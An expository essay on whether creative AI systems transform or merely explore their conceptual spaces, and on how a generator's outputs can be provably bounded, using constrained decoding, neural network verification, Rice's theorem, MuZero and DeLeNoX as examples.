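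This seems to make transformation a property of the generator, but it still depends on the choice of description in another way. A creator's topology gives probabilities that depend on what the creator already knows, so they can change with every discovery. Such changes are still ordinary exploration. Transformation happens when the creator gets stuck and a separate, higher-level search replaces the whole topology.

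Someone else could describe both searches as one process that follows the same instructions throughout, behaving one way while things go well and another way after getting stuck. A golfer who always tries a new mental image after ten bad shots may be transforming her game each time, or she may be following a single habit. If a program has a separate module for each search, that is a good reason to describe them as two processes, but we have no code to inspect in Kekulé's case.

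A bound that excluded ring-shaped molecules was correct before 1865 only if chemists then had no chance of thinking of one. But they could have proposed the same molecules up to 1865 whether or not they had that chance, so a record of a generator's past outputs may not show whether it could not produce something or had just not produced it yet.

### A learner with a fixed starting point

One reply to all this is to say exactly whose description has to change. Espírito Santo and colleagues do this with their learner, which guesses the rules behind the artefacts it meets. If *M*(σ) is its guess after a sequence σ, the next artefact α is transformative when

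*M*(σ) ≠ *M*(σ ⋄ α)

The diamond adds α to the end of the sequence.

They illustrate it with a customer in a record shop who wants "grey music", a genre the assistant has never heard of. She explains it only by naming songs, starting with "Le Freak" by Chic, and he revises his idea of the genre as she goes on. The set of songs that count as grey music stays the same throughout. Only the assistant's account of it is transformed, much as the arrival of flight changed the biologists' model but not the laws of physics.

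The definition also needs a starting point. Suppose the fifth song changes the assistant's guess and no later song does. Someone who counts from the first song will find a transformation, but someone who treats the first five as preparation will find only exploration of a fixed genre. Espírito Santo and colleagues accept that where preparation ends is subjective in real cases, so one can separate transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a start. Banzhaf and Taylor faced much the same choice when they picked a baseline.

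After that choice, the definition supports proofs. For example, only a new artefact can transform a learner that ignores order and repetition. An old song adds nothing to the set of songs such a learner has heard, so its guess stays the same. This is not true of all learners, since a repeated artefact can transform one that only counts artefacts. A new song does not always transform the listener either, because a stubborn assistant may give the same answer whatever he hears. These results do not depend on what anyone thinks of the songs.

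Defining transformation relative to a particular learner also means that an artefact can transform its audience without transforming its maker. In *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026), one model, the Creator, produces outputs for another, the Appraiser. An output scores well if learning from it greatly reduces the Appraiser's error. The Creator is frozen, meaning that training no longer changes it, so the paper classes its outputs as exploration of an existing space. Under Espírito Santo's definition, the same outputs could be transformative for the Appraiser. A bound on the Creator's outputs would still hold however much the Appraiser learned.

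### Does changing an axiom change the most?

Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, try to show that some changes are more transformational than others because of where they fall in a science. They define their terms precisely enough to answer part of Ritchie's complaint. They also explain how their model supports five operations that he said any conceptual space should support, such as locating an artefact in the space and revising the space to admit a new one.

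They represent a science as a network of constraints. Each constraint is the set of artefacts that satisfy it. An arrow runs from *u* to *v* if *u* is a stricter version of *v*, so that everything satisfying *u* also satisfies *v*. In that case *u* depends on *v*. Constraints that depend on nothing are axioms, and the others are rules. The arrows never form a loop.

In Newtonian physics, for example, absolute time is an axiom and the formula for momentum, *p* = *mv*, is a rule that depends on it. When relativity replaced the axiom, the formula had to become *p* = *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

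The transformative potential of a constraint is the number of other constraints that depend on it, directly or through intermediate ones:

*T*(*v*) = |depends(*v*)|

(This *T* is a count and has nothing to do with traversal rules.) Schapiro and colleagues prove that if a space contains at least one rule, the constraint with the greatest potential is an axiom. Their proof amounts to this:

1. Of all the rules, take the one with the most dependents and call it *r*.
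2. Since *r* is not an axiom, it depends on some other constraint, *u*.
3. Everything that depends on *r* also depends on *u*, and so does *r* itself. So *u* has at least one more dependent than *r*.
4. No rule has more dependents than *r*, so *u* must be an axiom.

The proof is valid, but it uses no facts about science. The same reasoning shows that the person with the most descendants in a family tree is always someone whose parents are not on it, because any parent has at least one more descendant than their child. If a genealogist finds that person's mother in a parish register and adds her to the tree, she becomes the person with the most descendants. Similarly, a constraint may be an axiom only because whoever drew the network stopped there.

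The theorem is also narrower than its title, "Modifying Axioms has the Most Transformative Potential", might suggest. It covers changing an existing constraint, but not adding or removing one. It also does not show that every axiom scores higher than every rule, since an axiom with no dependents scores zero.

More importantly for bounds, the measure counts dependent constraints and not new outputs. The toy melodies show how far apart these can be:

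| Constraint | Melodies allowed | Depends on | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four notes from A to D | 256 | nothing (axiom) | 2 |
| No repeated notes | 108 | four notes from A to D | 1 |
| Moves of one step only | 16 | both of the others | 0 |

Suppose someone changes the axiom to exclude the single melody D–D–D–D. The axiom has the greatest potential of the three constraints, but the other two still allow the same 108 and 16 melodies, because D–D–D–D already broke both of them. Now suppose they leave the axiom alone and relax the last constraint to allow moves of two steps as well. That constraint has zero potential, but relaxing it admits fifty new melodies, so a generator that makes every melody it allows would go from 16 outputs to 66.

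Schapiro and colleagues call their measure a potential and propose that it explains why some discoveries had such wide consequences. It may be a reasonable guide to how much of a textbook someone will have to rewrite, but not to how far a generator's outputs will spread.

Even Kekulé's ring can count as a change to either a rule or an axiom in such a network, depending on how the old theory is written. One chemist might write it as "carbon has four bonds, hydrogen has one, and the carbons form a string". This is a stricter version of the constraint on bonds, so it is a rule, and Kekulé changed it without changing the axiom. Another might write "the carbons form a string" as a separate constraint that doesn't mention bonds. Kekulé then changed an axiom, because that constraint depends on nothing else in the network.

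### Naming the description

Whether a system is transformational has a definite answer once someone specifies a set of rules, whose rules they are, and the date from which to count changes, just as there is a definite answer to whether a country has amended its constitution since 1950. Without those details, two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is transformational.

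The distinction matters when someone argues that a system is safe because it only explores. A developer of virtual creatures might say this truthfully, since every creature grows from a genome of 100 numbers in a fixed format. A reviewer who had considered only crawling and walking might call the same system transformational once a creature flew, and would be equally right. The developer's bound on genomes would still hold, but it doesn't show whether the creatures can get over a fence. To find that out, someone has to work out what the permitted genomes can do.

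## If the space is fixed, can the outputs be bounded in advance?

Proving a useful bound on a generator's outputs takes some work, even when its rules stay fixed. The proof for Boden's necklaces needed only a few lines of algebra, and researchers now have methods for proving bounds for game levels, structured text and small neural networks. Each method depends on reasoning about many outputs at once instead of checking them one by one.

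### Mazes that always have a solution

Many video games create their levels automatically, and a level that nobody can finish spoils the game. Smith and Mateas (2011), in *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation*, proposed describing the desired levels in logic and using a general-purpose program called a solver to find them. The description consists mainly of choice rules, which list what may be true of a level, and integrity constraints, which list what must not be true. The solver looks for answer sets, collections of facts that fit the whole description.

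For example, a choice rule might allow rain, a running sprinkler, both or neither, which gives four answer sets. Adding the constraint that the sprinkler never runs in the rain leaves three.

Their main example is a maze of coloured tiles on a six-by-six grid. A player can step to a neighbouring tile if its colour matches the current tile's or is next to it on a wheel of six colours. For example, a player can step from red to yellow but not from red to blue. Five lines of code specify that each tile has one colour and that the maze has one start and one finish. These lines allow 6³⁶ × 36 × 36 mazes, or about 10³¹, including many that are impossible to finish.

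Smith and Mateas then add rules that work out where the player can be after each number of steps, and that count reaching the finish as a victory. One short constraint excludes every maze without a victory:

`:- not victory.`

Another excludes mazes that the player could finish before step 22, because they would be too easy.

The solver can reject a maze before completing it. Suppose the start is a red tile in a corner and both its neighbours are green. The player cannot move, whatever the colours of the other 33 tiles, so the solver can reject about 5 × 10²⁵ colourings at once and go back to change one of the three tiles. Every maze it outputs has a solution. In Wiggins's terms, the logic program is *R* and the solver is *T*, and aberration cannot occur because the solver outputs only what *R* allows.

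The same approach works for more complicated games. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) describes Sturgeon, a level generator that can represent a game's mechanics as rules for rewriting tiles. It then generates a level together with a playthrough that must finish the level. To make levels that were certain to be unsolvable, the researchers instead added a constraint that the player could never get from the start to the goal.

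Generators that learn from examples do not provide this guarantee, because the examples may not show everything that makes a level playable. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a test of 250 levels from a generator that took plain-language instructions. A search program solved 88.4% of them, with up to five attempts per level. The other 29 levels may have been impossible or too hard for that program.

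A logical guarantee covers only the properties the designer has encoded. Smith and Mateas could not define the difficulty of a maze, so they ruled out particular ways a maze could be too easy. The rules also have to match the game. If the finished game allowed diagonal moves but the solver's rules did not, a player might find a much shorter route than the solver could. Designers often discover which constraints they need by looking at bad levels from an early version.

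### What a sample of levels leaves out

Expressive range analysis is a common way to study level generators without proving anything about them. *Visualising Generative Spaces Using Convolutional Neural Network Embeddings* (2022) credits it to Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead, who introduced it in 2010. A designer generates a set of levels, scores each on measures such as difficulty or how straight the path is, and plots the scores to see what the generator tends to make.

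An empty region of the chart may contain levels that are impossible or merely rare. If one level in 10,000 has a fatal flaw, a sample of 1,000 levels has about a 90% chance of missing it:

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

With 30,000 levels the chance falls to about 5%. A larger sample gives better evidence that a flaw is rare, but it cannot show that the flaw is impossible unless it includes every level the generator can make.

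Bazzaz and Cooper (2025), in *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, combined the charts with a solver, Sturgeon. They cut *Super Mario Bros.* levels into 2,302 segments and measured each segment's density (how many tiles were not background) and difficulty (how many tiles held enemies or hazards, including gaps). Then they used Sturgeon to generate new segments with combinations of density and difficulty that were rare or missing. Its coverage of the chart differed markedly from its coverage when generating levels at random.

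This method can distinguish between an impossible level and one the solver hasn't found yet. If a solver that searches exhaustively reports that no solution exists, the level is impossible under the rules. But the solver may run out of time first. With the strictest of three sets of rules for which tiles could go together, Sturgeon produced a level in 177 of 200 attempts, failed in two and hit the 15-minute limit in 21. Those 21 attempts don't establish whether a level was possible, even though the space was fixed and finite.

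### Masking a language model's next token

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the software can pick.

Suppose *L* is the set of acceptable texts and *x* is the text so far. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the valid next tokens as

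*c*(*x*) = {*v* ∈ *V* : *xvy* ∈ *L* for some *y*}

Here *V* is the vocabulary, and *xvy* means *x* followed by *v* and then *y*. A token is valid if some continuation, possibly an empty one, would complete an acceptable text. The software sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and scales up the probabilities of the valid ones so that they add to 1. *GrammarRL* (2026) also describes this procedure.

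The toy melodies show why this involves looking ahead. Let *L* be the 24 four-note melodies that never play the same note twice in a row and end on the note they began with. After A–B, the next note can't be B, which would be a repeat. It can't be A either, because the melody would then have to end A–A. Only C and D are valid. If the model gave A, B, C and D probabilities of 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%, the software would choose C two-thirds of the time and D one-third.

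When *L* comes from a grammar, such as the rules for a programming language's punctuation and nesting, software can work out the valid tokens without listing the texts. The proof holds even if the model has billions of parameters that nobody understands, because the software never lets an invalid token through.

If the text has a maximum length, the software may choose valid tokens at every step and still run out of room before it closes all the brackets. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JSON, a common format for data records, and a limit of 120 tokens. XGrammar, a popular decoder, produced valid JSON in 93% to 95% of cases, depending on the language model.

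Their own decoder, SWYB, also estimates how many tokens it would need to finish from each point, and discards any option it can't guarantee to finish within the token limit. They prove that everything it returns follows the grammar. If it can't guarantee a valid answer within the limit, it reports this instead of returning an invalid one. In their tests, 100% of its outputs were valid in JSON, the database language SQL and a logical notation for planning drone flights.

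A valid SQL query can still return the wrong result. SWYB's queries returned the correct one only 52% to 63% of the time, again depending on the model. Similarly, a JSON record can contain any sentence inside quotation marks, so guaranteeing valid JSON helps the program that reads the record but does not ensure that the sentence is true or harmless.

Masking can also make the outputs worse. Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, point out that masking favours some valid texts more than the model would. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time, but only 1% of its continuations from A are valid. It starts with B the other 10% of the time, and 90% of those continuations are valid. If the model generated texts freely and kept only the valid ones, about 9% of them would start with A. With masking, 90% of the outputs start with A. The bound holds either way, because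 masking changes how often each valid text appears but doesn't allow invalid ones.

### Computing a neural network's output range

Researchers can also prove bounds on a neural network's outputs from its weights, without masking anything. They usually specify a range of inputs and show that no input in that range produces an unwanted output.

Take a tiny network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Another does the same with −*x*. The network adds the two results:

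*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time. Splitting the range of *x* at zero gives a tighter bound. The first neuron outputs 0 when *x* is negative and the second outputs 0 when *x* is positive, so *y* never exceeds 1.

A larger network with 300 neurons of this kind could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, so verification programs prove as much as they can before splitting the problem into cases. The best ones track how each neuron's output depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds than treating the neurons separately, and they split only where the bound is still too loose.

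*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current programs verify neural networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. One set of problems used networks with five inputs and 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of these problems originally took days to solve, and the competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

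One of the benchmarks tests a generator, a network that draws a camera image of a car at a requested distance, using four random numbers to vary the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier tries to prove that this estimate stays close to the requested distance for all inputs within a small range. A successful proof would cover only the second network's estimate, so it wouldn't show that every image contains a recognisable car.

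Most of these proofs concern small networks, small ranges of inputs or both. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, and the problems set for it involved changing the pixels of particular images. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, used networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because its designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The language model Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

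The networks that are easiest to verify may be less accurate. The two vision transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another benchmark used image classifiers trained specifically to make their behaviour provable, but α,β-CROWN still reached the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 problems.

A computed guarantee also depends on the verifier. Eight of the thirteen programs in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the necessary counterexample. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which matters when an output is very close to the limit.

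### More texts than anyone could check

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵ options for each token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the number of possibilities is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer will ever go through all these texts.

A proof can still cover every possible output, as it did for the necklaces, and a grammar mask, such as one for SQL, works on all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts as easily as on a hundred. Size becomes a serious obstacle when the unwanted texts share no property that a computer can check. Bad advice is an example, since nobody has written a grammar that permits only good advice.

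### A space that contains everything

Without a mask, an ordinary language model does not rule out any of those texts. It calculates a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the scores are *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, token *i* has probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

The exponential function is always positive, so every token has some chance, however low its score. Three tokens that score 5, 2 and −10, for example, have probabilities of about 95.3%, 4.7% and 3 in 10 million. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive.

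The support of a generator is the set of outputs that have more than zero probability. For a language model that samples from the full softmax, the support is every string of tokens up to the length limit, and training cannot change this, although it can make some strings vastly more likely than others. Boden's program with a dictionary and a grammar could never produce "priest conspiration sprug", but a language model could. (In practice, computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, but this is a side effect of the arithmetic and hardly a safeguard.)

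So the space is fixed, but softmax implies only that the output will be a string of tokens, which is not a useful bound.

Many systems drop the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the three-token example, top-k with *k* = 2 drops only the last token, while top-p with *p* = 0.95 drops the last two, because the first reaches 95% by itself. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities, as it does with a grammar mask.

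Truncation makes some texts impossible because it sets the probability of the dropped tokens to exactly zero. But it drops tokens because they are unlikely at that point, not because they are harmful or wrong, and the same token may be among the most likely a few words later. With *k* = 50, the model could still produce up to 50¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁶⁹⁹) texts of 1,000 tokens from a single prompt.

It is easy to test whether a particular text is reachable from a given prompt by running the model along the text and checking that each token survives truncation. Showing that no reachable text has some unwanted property is much harder, because the search has to cover all of them. The prompt also affects which texts are reachable, as the starting set does in Ritchie's account of search. A sentence that a model would never produce in answer to one question may be its most likely output when a user asks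 the model to repeat it.

Some systems don't truncate at all. The model card *Kimi K3* reports test results that used a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks but 1.0 for agentic tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions. A top-p of 1.0 keeps every token.

Another option is to bound the probability of an unwanted output instead of trying to exclude it. *BEAVER* (2025) introduces a verifier that does this by exploring a model's possible responses to a prompt. Suppose it finds complete responses that meet a requirement, with a total probability of 90%, and others that violate it, with a total of 3%. The remaining 7% is unexplored, so the probability that the model meets the requirement is between 90% and 97%. Further exploration can narrow this range. These bounds are more reliable than an estimate from a sample, which can easily miss rare responses, but they apply only to the prompts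 someone has checked. Even a small probability of an unwanted output may be too high for a system that answers millions of questions a day.

Leaving material out of a model's training does not bound its outputs either. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but Constantin reports that the model still solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on that data.

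### When the outputs are programs

A mask can guarantee that a generator writes only valid programs in some language, but a theorem limits what anyone can guarantee about how those programs behave when they run.

Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input, not how it is written. According to the theorem, if some programs have such a property and others do not, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

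For example, consider the property of revealing a password on at least one input. The proof shows that a procedure for detecting such programs would solve another problem that is known to be unsolvable:

1. Suppose a procedure *D* can always tell whether a program ever reveals the password.
2. Take any program *M* and any input *w* for it.
3. Write a new program, *N*, that first runs *M* on *w*, ignores the result, and then reveals the password.
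4. If *M* eventually stops, *N* goes on to reveal the password. If *M* runs forever, *N* never gets that far and reveals nothing.
5. So *D*'s answer about *N* also settles whether *M* stops on *w*.

No procedure can settle this for every *M* and *w*, a result that goes back to Turing in 1936. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that reads another program's code, works out whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, this program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

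The proof works for other properties if step 3 replaces the program that reveals the password with any program that has the property. If a program that runs forever and outputs nothing already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

The difficulty can arise even in short programs. For example, a program could check each even number above 2 in turn and reveal the password if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that this program never reveals the password would also prove Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

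For a generator of programs, then, a complete description of the space may not be enough to bound the outputs. The rules might allow any valid Python program and never change. The generator would be exploratory on any reasonable definition, but no general method could sort its possible outputs into those that reveal the password and those that don't. Limiting the programs to 1,000 characters makes the set finite, so a correct list of which ones reveal the password must exist, but the theorem still implies that no single method can produce the right list for every length limit.

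### Restricted languages and conservative checks

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program in a general-purpose language. Bounding a generator's outputs doesn't require such a procedure, and there are two common ways to do it.

One way around the proof is to restrict the language. Step 3 works only if *M* can be any program, including one that runs forever. Smith and Mateas note that their maze language cannot express infinite loops, and that its solvers always finish. Guaranteeing that programs finish would not be enough on its own. A program that only adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers always finishes, but no general procedure can decide whether such a program returns zero for some input. The mazes are easier because they have a limited number of tiles and colours, so a solver could in principle try every combination.

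The other way is to keep the general-purpose language and use a conservative check, which accepts a program only if it can prove that the program is safe. It rejects all others, including some safe ones it can't decide about, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Type checkers, which look for mistakes such as dividing a number by a word, work this way. Many reject a program because of a mistake in code that would never run.

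*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies such checks while a language model is still writing. In its introductory example, the model has to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and has written "1+2" so far. The next token can't be "+", because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. But it can be another "2", because the model might go on to write "1+221", which adds two odd numbers to get 222. A grammar for sums would have allowed both tokens.

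ChopChop also makes a model write only programs that pass a type check, in a subset of TypeScript. Deciding whether an unfinished program has an acceptable completion is impossible in general, even when a finished program is easy to check. ChopChop therefore relies on user-written rules that narrow the possible completions to an approximation of the acceptable ones.

A bound depends on every finished program passing a sound check. While the model is writing, an approximation that is too generous may lead the software to waste time on dead ends, and one that is too strict keeps the model from writing some good programs. A check that rejected everything would still guarantee the bound, so a conservative check is worth using only if it lets enough good programs through.

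## Does a system that learns its own representation transform its space?

Smith and Mateas chose the coloured tiles for their mazes, and programmers write the grammars that mask a language model's tokens. Many AI systems instead learn how to represent their problem, often in a form that people find hard to read. If a conceptual space is a way of thinking, such a system seems to change its space as it learns, and a bound proved beforehand might no longer hold. Whether it holds depends on which rules the learning affects: the constraint rules *R*, the traversal rules *T* or the evaluation rules *E*.

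### Planning without the rules of chess

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its programmers gave it the rules but no records of human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses both to look ahead, concentrating on promising moves. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to the outcomes of the games.

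Its successor, MuZero, looks ahead without a copy of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that it learns together:

- The representation function turns recent positions, or recent screens of a video game, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any points scored.
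- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and an estimate of the outcome.

To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies its representation function once and its dynamics function five times. It is trained only on how well it predicts moves, points and outcomes, so the hidden state doesn't have to match the real board or contain enough information to redraw it.

MuZero still matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in all three board games, and it set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules even when MuZero searched for ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training.

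Schrittwieser and colleagues write that such an agent can invent rules internally. These are rules for planning, so they belong to *T*, and inventing them does not transform the space. AlphaZero removes illegal moves throughout its search, whereas MuZero removes them only at the first step, where it chooses the move it will play. Deeper in the search, MuZero may try illegal moves or carry on after checkmate. The move it plays is always legal, so "every move is legal" is a correct bound throughout training.

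That bound depends on the removal step. MuZero quickly learns to avoid illegal moves deeper in the search, but a network that has only learned to avoid them may still give them a small probability, as a language model does with unlikely tokens. Training also doesn't make any new games possible, because a program that picked legal moves at random would have some chance, however small, of playing any game that MuZero plays.

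The equivalent bound for Atari is less useful. Every action is one of the 18 that the controls allow, but knowing this doesn't let us predict MuZero's score.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A system can keep to the rules of chess and still learn ideas that people don't have. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts emerged in AlphaZero's network during training. But a strong network's concepts may not all be human. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in its deeper layers.

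Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract concepts that were new to people. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity at the same step of the two lines, they looked for a *v* with few non-zero entries such that

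*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)

This produced many candidate concepts, which went through two filters. The first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions, and it removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest because they did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

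Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four of the remaining concepts. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
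| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They accept that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than these concepts. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The reported standard error also looks too small. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the numbers of gains, ties and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts.

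One puzzle shows what an unfamiliar idea might look like. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to the square e3, while AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop.

All these moves are legal, so if *R* is the ordinary rules of chess, the grandmasters gained a new *T*. Someone who took *R* to be the principles of sound human play might call the same lesson transformational, because giving up a queen for less valuable pieces goes against those principles. The set of moves AlphaZero can play is the same under either description.

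### Spaceships and a changing measure of difference

DeLeNoX, a program that draws spaceships for arcade games, changes *E* instead. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues designed it to alternate between two phases (*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, 2013).

In the exploration phase, an evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to small networks that draw the ships. A ship must be in one piece and fill at least half the height and width of the picture. Among ships that qualify, the algorithm favours those that differ most from their nearest neighbours. This method is called novelty search because it rewards only difference.

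In the transformation phase, DeLeNoX trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each ship's picture into 64 numbers and then approximately reconstructs the picture from them. An accurate reconstruction depends on capturing patterns common among the ships found so far. The next exploration phase measures the difference between two ships by the distance between their sets of 64 numbers, so retraining the autoencoder changes which ships count as different.

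Liapis and colleagues ran six rounds, each producing 1,000 ships, and another six without retraining the autoencoder for comparison. The drawing networks grew more complex in both series. The ships progressed from simple V shapes to curves and spikes with retraining, but stayed much simpler without it. This suggests that retraining helped, although they compared only one series of each kind. The later ships may have become too complex for 64 numbers to describe well.

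The requirements for an acceptable ship stayed the same throughout, and so did the drawing format, which provides a useful bound. Each picture is 49 pixels wide and 49 high, and its right half mirrors its left, so only 25 columns can vary independently. Each column is either empty or contains one unbroken black bar. There are 49 × 50 / 2 = 1,225 possible bars, which makes 1,226 options per column. The number of possible ships is therefore at most

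1,226²⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷⁷

DeLeNoX can draw only a tiny part of the roughly 6 × 10³⁶⁸ symmetrical black-and-white pictures of this size. For example, it can't draw any ring, because a column through the hole would need two separate bars. Retraining its autoencoder doesn't change this.

Liapis and colleagues think that exploration and transformation differ only in degree. They say the earlier searches could in principle have found every ship that DeLeNoX found after retraining, but were very unlikely to. They compare this to a painter who always uses the same technique and so never paints certain pictures, though no rule forbids them.

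This is a sensible way to describe creative habits, and Luke and Cronin's account of the benzene ring is similar. A bound, however, depends on which outputs are possible. Retraining made spiky ships more likely but could not make rings possible.

### Adding words to a programming language

Some systems that write programs learn a representation by adding new operations to their own programming language. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, starts with a few basic operations and uses them to solve simple tasks. It then looks for pieces of code that its solutions share and adds them to a library, so that later programs can use each piece as a single step. Among later systems, Stitch finds the shared pieces much faster than DreamCoder, and LILO uses a language model to help write the programs and name the pieces.

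The toy melodies show what this kind of library learning changes. Let the notes A, B, C and D be the basic operations, and let a generator write programs of up to four tokens, with no other rules. It can write

4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340

different melodies. Now add a fifth token, M, a macro that stands for A–B–C. The number of possible token strings becomes

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780

Eleven of these spell out A–B–C in full where M would do the same job, so there are 769 different melodies. The longest is M–M–M–M, which plays twelve notes. A generator without the macro would have to look for it among all the twelve-note melodies, of which there are

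4¹² = 16,777,216

If checking one melody takes a second, checking all 780 strings takes 13 minutes, while checking all the twelve-note melodies takes 194 days. (The macro is a disadvantage when it isn't needed, because 780 strings take longer to check than 340.)

The macro M doesn't make any new melody definable, because each M can be replaced with A–B–C to give the same melody in plain notes. If there were no limit on length, the generator could already write every finite sequence of the four notes, so adding M would not change which melodies it can reach.

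With a limit of four tokens, M does change the reachable set, and whether a bound still holds depends on how it is stated. Every note is still A, B, C or D, however many macros the generator learns, but melodies are no longer limited to four notes. If the generator then learns a macro for M–M–M–M, it can write 48 notes with four tokens, and another macro of the same kind raises that to 192. A limit on program length therefore bounds melody length only if it applies after every macro has been expanded.

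Some learned actions are more than abbreviations. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's conceptual space as the states and actions it knows about. By this definition, learning any new action changes the space, so learning M would too.

The main example is a robot that has to leave a room with the lights off. The lights stay off only while something is pressing a switch on the floor. The robot knows how to move around and how to push a box to an empty square, but no plan made from these actions will work. It has to discover that it can also push the box onto the switch.

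This discovery adds plans that the robot could not have made from its old list of actions, so a bound based on that list would fail. It would still be possible to bound the robot's behavior by everything its motors can do, because the robot was always physically able to push the box there and might even have done so by accident.

### What learning leaves fixed

Researchers often describe a learning agent with a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the chance that an action leads from one state to another. Lahikainen and colleagues show that whether learning counts as transformation depends on which parts of this description we treat as artefacts. If the artefacts are states, learning changes *T* but not the conceptual space *C*.

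They also tried treating the artefacts as transitions, each consisting of a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s*′. A transition then belongs to *C* if

π(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) > α

Here π is the agent's policy, so the first term is the probability that the agent takes the action. The second term is the probability that the action leads to *s*′, and α is a threshold that someone has to choose.

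Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen in a certain position 1% of the time, and we ignore the opponent's reply so that the result of the move is certain. If α is 5%, the sacrifice is outside *C*. If training then raises its probability to 40%, the sacrifice enters *C*, so learning has transformed the space. Treating whole sequences of states and actions as artefacts has a similar effect.

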